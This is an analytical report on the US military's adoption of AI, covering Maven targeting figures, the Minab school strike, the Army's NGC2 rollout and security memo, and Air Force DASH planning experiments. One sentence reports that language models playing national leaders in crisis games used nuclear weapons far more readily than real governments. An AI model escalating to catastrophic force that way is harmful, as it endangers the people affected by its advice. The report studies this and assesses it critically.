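Palantir itself may be harder to replace. Ryan Samuelson, the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, said little else on the market had a comparable ontology. The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data that belong to the department, which should help if the department wants to leave Palantir. But it would still have to move the connectors, the mappings and the tools that staffs have built on them.

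### Transportation Command's 33 apps

Samuelson's command, Transcom, moves American troops and cargo around the world and takes the sick and injured to hospitals. It was an early user of Maven, and it tried a different way of making software when the Iran war began. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes this approach, based on an interview with Samuelson.

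The command already had data scientists and engineers, but they worked in another building and learned what operators needed by email. Its leaders moved them onto the floor of the operations centre, where they could see the movement of forces and the Iranian counterattacks on the same screens as everyone else. When operators brought them a problem, the specialists had 24 hours to produce a first working version of an app, which they then improved in response to complaints. They built roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks.

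One of the first users was the command's political adviser, who was receiving large numbers of State Department cables. A few lines in a long cable might be very important, for instance if they reported that a country had closed its airspace to American military flights. The specialists built a tool that read all the cables and summarised the ones likely to affect transport. Before that, people would have had to search hundreds of pages as they came in.

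They then used the tool on the command's data in Maven, including data on flights and cargo. Each morning the commander, General Randall Reed, could ask what had happened in the last 24 hours and in about 15 seconds get a summary that included the number of late movements. According to Samuelson, that summary used to take four or five people several hours.

If it took five people three hours, the command saved 15 hours of work a day. An officer might still want to spend half an hour checking the summary against the records, which would reduce the saving to 14 and a half hours. Checking matters more for the cables than for the count of late aircraft, because a wrong count is easy to spot, but nobody notices a missing cable until a pilot asks for permission to cross a border.

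Samuelson gave no error rate, and an "app" here can be as simple as a dashboard. Some of the prototypes are still in use, which implies that others are not. Abandoning a prototype is reasonable when it took only a day to make. Staff can now try a tool for a few days and discard it, even if it would once have needed its own contract.

The people were as important as the software. Transportation Command had spent years putting its data into Maven, and it had specialists who knew the data and could sit beside the operators. A command with a new licence but no such data or specialists would be unlikely to get 33 apps in two weeks.

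### Targets processed and targets struck

Officials usually describe Maven's effect on combat with large numbers, and these need some care because they do not all count the same thing.

An unnamed NGA official reported the most dramatic increase in the number of targets staffs processed each day, from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with computer vision, then to 5,000 after Claude was added to the platform. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, takes these figures from Manson's book on the project.

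"Processing" a target could mean anything from checking a yellow box to preparing a complete strike proposal. A staff may process a target and reject it, or approve it and never have an aircraft free to attack it. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, reported the same figures as targets that American forces were *hitting* each day. CSIS describes the last step in those figures as a fivefold increase in targeting speed. CSIS also credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, while The Decoder reports that Claude *suggested* roughly 1,000 that day.

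Stanley said in September that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. More than 1,000 were struck on the first day, so the average for the remaining days was closer to 320. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, though "supporting" a strike could mean anything from finding the target to displaying it on a map.

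| Figure | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 a day | Targets processed before computer vision | Unnamed NGA official |
| 1,000 a day | Targets processed with computer vision | The same official |
| 5,000 a day | Targets processed with an LLM added | The same official |
| Over 1,000 | Targets struck in the first 24 hours | CSIS |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck, about 340 a day | Stanley |

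If the 5,000 figure is right, US forces struck on average about 7% of the number of targets they could process, so something other than target processing limited the strikes. It could have been the supply of missiles and aircraft, legal review, or a shortage of targets worth striking. Stanley asked whether the military had the logistics to sustain such a war for months or years.

By July, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven can process 5,000 targets a day, but that capacity is of little use when few targets remain.

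Maven also appears to greatly reduce the staff needed. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that was famous for its efficiency. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell. Exercises involve no real civilians and fewer surprises than combat, so the comparison is most useful as a measure of how much routine work the software removes.

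People may also have little time to check the results. If a cell of 20 worked in two shifts, ten people would be on duty at any hour. Assuming they took no breaks and had no other duties, each target could get a little over 14 minutes of one person's attention at 1,000 targets a day, and less than three minutes at 5,000. A larger staff would have more time for each target but would reduce the savings in staff.

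### Accuracy and results

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The wartime figures cannot support that conclusion, because they measure output and not errors. Testing it would require knowing how many of the 13,000 targets were correctly identified, and how that compares with earlier campaigns.

The nearest thing to a test comes from Somalia, where Maven's vision models arrived in December 2017, according to Manson. Namir Shabibi, writing for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, compared alleged American strikes in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum count of civilians killed from 25 to 79. Reports of civilian deaths or injuries followed about one strike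 in seven before Maven and more than one in five after it.

Most of the threefold rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. President Trump had also loosened the rules just before, by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had to meet a standard of near certainty. That change alone could explain the difference, and Shabibi grants that other factors contributed. Since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, outsiders cannot separate its effect from those of other factors.

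The Somali data are therefore weak evidence that Maven made strikes more dangerous for civilians. They are somewhat better evidence against the claim that it made strikes safer, since an obvious improvement should have been visible despite the noise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version for Airwars, concludes that the analysis found no evidence of reduced harm.

A strike can be wrong even when the AI model behind it detects an object correctly. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven correctly detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The only survivor, a man named Barakat, said the three people in the vehicle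 were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. He lost an arm, and the other two died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

A test of the vision model would have scored that detection as a success, even though the model did not determine whether the people in the vehicle were a threat.

The strategic results of the campaign against Iran have been disappointing even by its supporters' standards. In late November, nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass the Strait of Hormuz. Steckler judges that Maven and similar systems greatly increased the speed and scale of the airstrikes but brought no strategic success, and compares the count of targets to American counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam.

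Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at Carnegie, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This mistake can hardly be blamed on the targeting program, since nobody used it to judge whether the war was winnable. But a president could read 13,000 targets in 38 days as progress, when the figure measures only activity.

### The school in Minab

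On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report that KEYT carried, and other counts fall between the two.

The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school's building was inside the base until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had been open for years and had its own website.

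The evidence that the missile was American is strong. ProPublica reports that the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. On 7 March, Trump said without evidence that Iran was responsible. Four days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry said that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

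All of the detail about how this happened comes from unnamed sources, and the stories have grown since March:

- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but the people who planned the strike never saw it because their systems did not exchange data. The Decoder relays this from the Los Angeles Times.
- The department's target-development platform contained warnings to verify old intelligence again, and officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". Three sources told CNN so, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
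- Investigators in an unreleased internal review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. This is Bloomberg's account from September, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, retells it.

Erfan's headline makes a stronger claim than the list below it, which gives AI as one of four causes. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign as saying in March that people had made the mistake. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but also describes the target list that included the school as AI-generated.

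These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. The record of the building was wrong before any AI was involved, so the software did not create the error. But a wrong record becomes dangerous when a staff draws more than 1,000 targets from such records in a day and has little time to check each one. "Over-reliance on AI" may mean only that people trusted a list because a capable system had produced it, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias and have studied in experiments.

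The story of the lost note supports more integration, since a planner might have seen the note on the screen beside the building if it had been in the same data layer as the target. But if the CNN account is right, the platform displayed a warning and people went ahead anyway. In that case, better data connections would not have helped, though a rule that blocked a strike until someone had checked a recent photograph might have.

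Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI could make such errors faster if it simply copied existing military tasks. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

Such errors also predate Maven. An American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification. Lawfare cites the strike in arguing that the important question is how the department makes targeting decisions, whether or not AI is involved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a sign that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require whether or not the military uses computers to choose targets.

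Determining what AI contributed would require records showing whether a person or a program first proposed the building as a target, whether the reviewer saw the warning about its age, and how long the review took. The Pentagon has not published any such records, though software like Maven could make them easier to keep than whiteboards and email did.

Its investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to the CNN report. An official attributed the subsequent delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. The Associated Press (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but that by early July the administration had not directly accepted the blame. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded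 the findings on 13 July. The Pentagon still had not released them on 26 November.

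## The US Army's new command system and the obstacles that remain

In the war with Iran, Maven has mainly served high-level commands. The US Army is building a system called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to bring shared data and AI tools to its fighting units as well, down to soldiers in moving vehicles. NGC2 has commercial AI suppliers, flexible contracts and strong support from the Army's leaders, but it will still take years to spread. It is therefore a useful case for identifying the barriers that remain even when AI is cheap.

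### Four layers

The Army's older command systems each handled one function, such as artillery, logistics or airspace. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes NGC2 as four layers that all these functions share.

Suppose a scout marks an enemy tank on a tablet. A radio or satellite link (the transport layer) carries the report to a server in a command vehicle (infrastructure). Software there turns the report into a record in a common format that AI services can analyse (data). An artillery program and a supply program (applications) can then read the same record without anyone retyping it.

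The Army's budget request for fiscal year 2026 shows what each layer costs:

| Layer | Requested, in millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | $215 | 6% |
| Data | $140 | 4% |
| Infrastructure | $1,211 | 37% |
| Transport | $1,742 | 53% |

The AI tools are in the top two layers, which make up about 11% of the total. If all the software in those layers had been free, the Army would still have asked for nearly $3 billion. The shares may change, since much of the money pays for the first year of a 30-month effort to replace old network equipment. But cheaper AI models do little to reduce the cost of a system that is mostly radios, antennas and computers.

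The software contracts have still grown quickly. In July 2025 Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won $99.6 million to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and other partners, according to *Next Generation Command and Control prototype to be developed for U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2025). The 4th Infantry Division tried that version while Lockheed Martin developed a rival one with the 25th Infantry Division.

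In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer for the whole service, together with Palantir and the smaller company Raft. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that the award came under a ten-year agreement, capped at $20 billion, that covers anything the Army buys from Anduril. Lockheed kept the job of putting the system to work in the 25th Division.

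Two more awards followed in October. Anduril got a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, although the first period is worth only $162.8 million (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Nine other companies will share $93.6 million for a year's work on applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

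### The security memo

On 5 September 2025, about seven weeks after the prototype award, Army technology official Gabriele Chiulli called the system "very high risk" in an internal memo. As the prototype's authorising official, Chiulli was responsible for deciding whether it was secure enough to run. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) describes its findings.

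Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job. The system didn't log what users did, so nobody could have traced a leak. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had never assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws that still needed assessing. Chiulli feared that an adversary could get in and stay in undetected. Pomerleau quotes the memo's explanation for these problems, "a rush to get capabilities into the system", in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

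These faults are ordinary failures of access control and code review, unrelated to machine learning, but a shared data layer makes them worse. When artillery, supply and intelligence have separate systems, an intruder who breaks into one sees only that system's data, whereas in NGC2 the intruder might see all three. An AI assistant that searches the data for a user might have the same access, unless it checks what that user is allowed to see.

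Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That may well be true, since the code flaws Stone lists were in third-party applications. But the missing logs and access controls were faults of the whole system.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said in early October that suppliers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

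The public evidence for the fixes therefore came from the Army and its main supplier, and Congress wanted more evidence. The annual defence bill, as it stood in December 2025, would have withheld half of the programme's development money until the Army secretary sent lawmakers a report, according to The Washington Times (2025).

### How approval works now

In traditional accreditation, an official examines a finished system and signs an authority to operate. This suits a product that rarely changes. But NGC2 has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). If each application changed once a month, officials would have to examine more than 40 new versions a month, and the first approvals would be out of date before the last were signed.

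Under the alternative, a continuous authority to operate, officials approve how a supplier builds, scans and monitors its software, and the supplier can then release updates without seeking new approval each time. When the memo became public, Garciga said the Palantir cloud service that NGC2 relies on might get this status within a week.

By the summer of 2026 every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it entered the system, and security teams kept scanning it afterwards. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told reporters that taking everything apart for scans at the end "would take forever". During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This account, reported by Axios, also comes from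 Army officials, but it at least describes a specific event, and it shows a large improvement over a prototype that kept no logs.

Security measures can also get in the way of fighting. An early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to switch to a single login.

### Ten days in the desert

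In late July 2026, about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a mock battle in the Mojave Desert. They found live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). But hardware overheated, and soldiers cooled the antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections also failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets.

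A better language model would not have helped with any of these problems. Joe Welch, the Army official in charge of buying command systems, said it was easier to supply data and applications to higher headquarters than to get the right radios and small computers to lower-level units. Given the attention AI gets, one might expect roughly the reverse.

Data are a problem even where the hardware works. GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* quotes Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, describing its data as "siloed in all these different places". Steckler reports that in 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army programme that supplies AI to other programmes, said the data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. The Navy keeps only a tiny fraction of what its warships' sensors record.

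The Army nevertheless declared NGC2 "ready to scale" at the end of the exercise. In the official announcement, the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Ellis calls NGC2 "functional but not optimized" and expects the division, the unit with the most practice using it, to spend the next year refining how it fights with the system.

### Late 2026

III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving NGC2 equipment in September, but only the transport and infrastructure layers, which replace a network from 2004. I Corps, which commands Army divisions in the Pacific, is due to get all four layers, starting with software in October, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). On the adoption ladder, the radios and servers have reached fielding, while the AI tools are just moving from test to fielding.

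I Corps wants the system throughout its formation by the end of fiscal year 2027. Its commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, said in October that this depended on resources and was "not in my job jar". Congress had not yet approved the money. *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) gives the 2027 request as $904 million, whereas Axios and DefenseScoop put it at about $4 billion. The smaller figure covers research, development and scaling, so the larger one probably includes most of the hardware.

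GAO found in August 2026 that the Army had no estimate of the system's lifetime cost. It also found that the Army had a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but no schedule for which units would get the system each year after 2027. In April 2025 GAO had made much the same criticism of the Pentagon's wider plan to connect all the services. The department accepted the recommendations on NGC2 and said it was acting on them.

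GAO reports that equipping the 4th Division costs over $1 billion. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the four corps or any upkeep. GAO also reports that officials expected to equip two units a year. The 14 units other than the 4th Division would therefore take about seven years and be finished in 2033, a year late. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators in May that even five years was too slow for the divisions and that two or three would be better, which would mean equipping more than three divisions a year.

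### Steckler's eight barriers

NGC2 is one programme, and its troubles could be peculiar to it. Steckler's study for the Carnegie Endowment looks for obstacles across the US military, using autonomous drones as its main case. It draws on Steckler's own service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. It groups the obstacles into eight barriers:

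| Barrier | An example from the study |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, though units had begun leaving the drones at home |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator, a plan to field thousands of drones by August 2025, delivered hundreds |
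| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone to pay for a better one |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing and evaluation | Testing takes 21% of the development cost of fixed-wing aircraft |
| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis |
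| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Interviews and cases like these help identify barriers, but they are a poor basis for ranking them because they do not measure how much delay each one causes. They do show how an institution can keep itself from recognizing a failure. In 2021, the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to pairing Apaches with Shadows, an effort Steckler now considers a wasted decade.

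Drones are among the hardest cases, and Steckler says software-only tools are simpler to build and spread. A planning program needs no factory and need not navigate without GPS, so the industrial barrier and part of the technical one matter much less. Testing is cheaper, although realistic tests of military tools are still hard to design. Tools that do not use force need fewer approvals than weapons. But software still needs data centres, which can face limits on electricity and opposition from local residents, and language models still produce false information.

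Culture and integration are the barriers that still affect software most. The best example is the warship captain's decision to wait, although it rests on one interview with a naval officer. The update was ready to install, but the captain was unsure about using the AI system in combat. Steckler thinks better doctrine and training might have given the captain reason to trust it. A cheaper model would have made no difference. The captain may have been right to wait, because it is risky to learn how new software behaves during combat.

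Steckler expects a major war against an equal opponent to remove most of the political and bureaucratic barriers. Integration would still be difficult because soldiers would have to learn new methods while fighting.

### Suppliers with conditions

A company that supplies AI can also set terms for its use. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over Anthropic's demand for guardrails on the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then signed contracts without those guardrails with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and both companies subsequently faced criticism and resignations, according to Steckler.

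The department has reason to resist such terms. If a company can forbid some uses of its model, a commander may discover during an operation that a tool is unavailable, or that lawyers disagree about whether its use is allowed. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how their armies fight.

Anthropic's position is easier to understand when compared with the government's own rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls the directive loose by design because it leaves a great deal of freedom to decide what is appropriate. The department can also rewrite the directive on its own, whereas a contract term changes only if both sides agree. It was under orders to update the directive by September 2026.

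New contracts give the department other suppliers, but another model would still have to be integrated into Maven. Using an open-weight model would remove the supplier's veto.

NGC2's designers have tried to make suppliers replaceable. Welch's office plans to keep adding and dropping vendors, and Anduril has said that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command software. This should work for applications, which all read from the same data layer. The data layer will be harder to replace because the other tools depend on it, which is also why Palantir's ontology is hard to replace in Maven.

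### Testing as safeguard and as obstacle

Pentagon leaders tend to treat delay as the greater danger. Driscoll has said that moving too slowly is the biggest risk to national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back", and for reinventing how the military works rather than just adding AI to existing routines. The strategy counts as stated interest on the adoption ladder, but it puts pressure on everyone who has to approve a system.

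The best evidence for this view comes from Ukraine, which took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system before 2022 and can now do so in as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong with a new system, "we simply stop using it". A country fighting for survival may lose more people by waiting for a good drone than by using a bad one.

Skipping tests has often failed to save time in American weapons programmes. Lockheed blamed years of failed tests of the THAAD missile defence system on rushed development and poor quality control, and the Army did not get the system until 2008, 16 years after the contract. Replicator bought Switchblade drones quickly, but limited early testing had left them unready for the jamming in Ukraine. The DoD Inspector General (2025) warned that approving production of the Navy's MQ-25 unmanned aircraft before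 proper testing could lead to expensive redesign and further delay.

The Ukrainian approach works when a failure does little harm and is easy to see. A pilot whose drone misses its target sees the miss and can pick another model the next day. Chiulli's memo described a failure that is harder to notice. If an intruder read the division's plans through NGC2, the maps and messages would still work normally, and soldiers would have no reason to stop using them. Trial and error cannot find a fault like that, so someone has to look for it deliberately. The same applies to an AI summary that leaves out an important report.

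Army evaluators called NGC2's communications resilient after a trial in January and February 2026, but noted that the trial had not pushed them to full capacity. Soldiers lost their connections during a harder test in the desert in July.

NGC2 also provides little evidence that approval is the main obstacle. The Army's security review found serious faults within two months of the contract, but Garciga said suppliers fixed many of them in days or weeks. The rollout will take years. Driscoll told the Senate that its speed depended simply on spending, because the Army already knew what to do. However, the Army used unusually flexible procurement rules for NGC2. A programme under the ordinary rules might wait much longer, and nuclear systems need a separate certification.

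Continuous approval lets suppliers release updates faster, but it needs more skilled testers because the checking never ends. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts to its central testing office of nearly 74% in staff and 80% in budget. The Army's own test command evaluated NGC2, but only the central office is outside the services. Two of the office's former directors argued that the cuts could leave the military with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

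## Tests of AI in planning and crisis decisions

Commanders want AI mainly because it could produce more and better plans in less time. The US Air Force has tested this since April 2025 in a series of Las Vegas experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Other researchers have tested whether future officers trust machine advice too readily, and how large language models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis. The planning tools did well. The models in the crisis games used nuclear weapons far more readily than real governments have, although it is debatable how far this result applies to software that only advises a staff.

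### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has divided command and control into more than 50 decision points, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, and each of the first three experiments dealt with one of them. Software teams had at most two weeks to build a tool for each decision, working alongside the crews who would use it.

In an Air Force exercise called DASH in April 2025, American and Canadian air battle managers had to work out which actions, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying something on the battlefield, were possible, permitted and desirable. They worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then similar problems with software from four companies and a team of military coders. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision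 time fell seven-fold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did, with about as many errors. Because the crews always worked without the software first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Henley writes for Air Force public affairs, the source of most of the published DASH figures.

The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing the best weapon for a target, and seven teams took part. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is a 400-fold difference in time per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

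Some of the AI plans would not have worked. One of Claude's examples, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, was a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when they may not be able to detect their targets. Such a plan is harder to catch than an absurd one because it looks sensible unless the reader knows the forecast. Claude expected that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

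The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true, since people under pressure also produce many unworkable plans. The account also reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review the solutions to one problem, so in practice the software also has to choose which few to show.

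In the third experiment, in September 2025, human crews and AI systems produced full courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting warship. Six companies and a military team supplied the software, and the crews came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

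This comparison overstates the software's advantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) lists several reasons, mostly from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments. The problems were deliberately outside the crews' normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand. People forgot the material under stress, but the best software retained it. The company behind the 97% tool had also cleaned up all the spreadsheets and reworded the written guidance so that its program could use them. In a war, someone would have to keep doing this preparation as the data changed.

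The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% is for the human crews in general. Henley gives no scores for the other tools.

A more serious gap is that the simulation could not fully include weather. Organisers introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the third experiment provides little evidence that anyone had fixed the second experiment's problem with clouds.

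The unfamiliar problems are partly a flaw in the test, but they also resemble a real war, in which crews would face situations they had not trained for, with too little time and too much to remember. A tool that helps most under those conditions is worth having, even if its advantage over a rested, experienced staff would be smaller. But Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

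In May 2026 the Air Force linked all three functions in a larger experiment called MASH, again with seven teams. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six. This is one officer's impression after a week of practice. Ohlund's team was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared.

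| Experiment | Teams | People without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | 5 | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 7 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | 7 | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | 7 | 1 task in about an hour | 5 or 6 tasks in about an hour, by one officer's account |

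MASH did make progress on integration. The Air Force Research Laboratory built an orchestrator, a program that passed data between different companies' tools, so that one company's tool could choose weapons using another's list of targets. The Air Force used it again in a DASH experiment, which Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) dates to July. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, stresses that the government owns the orchestrator and can therefore change suppliers, but gives no figures for speed or workable plans, so the best figures are still those from 2025.

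All of these tools are at the test stage of adoption. The experiments used unclassified data, partly because getting new software approved for classified networks could take months.

### How software generates a course of action

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design that follows the steps of an ordinary military staff: analyse the mission, develop options, analyse them, and decide. Park works for South Korea's defence ministry. The design is a proposal but a useful guide to what such software has to do.

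In the example of the drifting warship, the commander wants to protect the ship for six hours, until a tug arrives, without using the tanker aircraft needed for the next day's missions. A language model can turn that intent into a goal and a set of limits. The software also needs information about the terrain, the weather, the enemy's forces and the enemy's likely actions. Park and colleagues warn that a wrong prediction about the enemy can ruin every plan based on it.

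The next step is to produce options. In MASH, one tool recommended actions, a second ranked the units that could carry out each action, and a third added the support they would need, such as refuelling. Four types of aircraft, five routes, six starting times and three refuelling plans make 360 possible plans. The program can discard those that break a rule, such as any that would leave an aircraft without fuel, and keep the rest. A human staff with 19 minutes would consider only a few of the 360.

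The software can then simulate each remaining plan many times, with different luck and enemy moves, and score the results. Suppose plan A saves the ship in 90% of runs but loses an aircraft in 10%, while plan B saves the ship in 80% and loses an aircraft in 2%. If the score is the first percentage minus the second, A wins by 80 to 78. If each lost aircraft counts double, B wins by 76 to 70, even though the simulated results are the same.

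The commander ought to choose how much an aircraft is worth, but may not know that a programmer has already done so.

The scoring also depends on what the simulation includes. If it leaves out clouds, an infrared-guided weapon scores equally well in any weather. One such omission can affect hundreds of plans, unlike the scattered mistakes of a tired staff. Because these software errors share a source, they are easy to repair once someone finds it. In the July 2025 experiment, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

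To find the fault, a person has to know roughly what a good plan looks like. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command and control programmes, argued for starting with narrow uses, where officers still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should be. Ohlund has described a later stage, with a human "on the loop", in which the computer makes, sorts and prioritises all the recommendations and a person makes some final decisions. At that stage, an officer could have little influence over which plans the computer produces, even if the officer approves every one.

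### Trust in machine advice

An officer who checks AI output can go wrong by accepting bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

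Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

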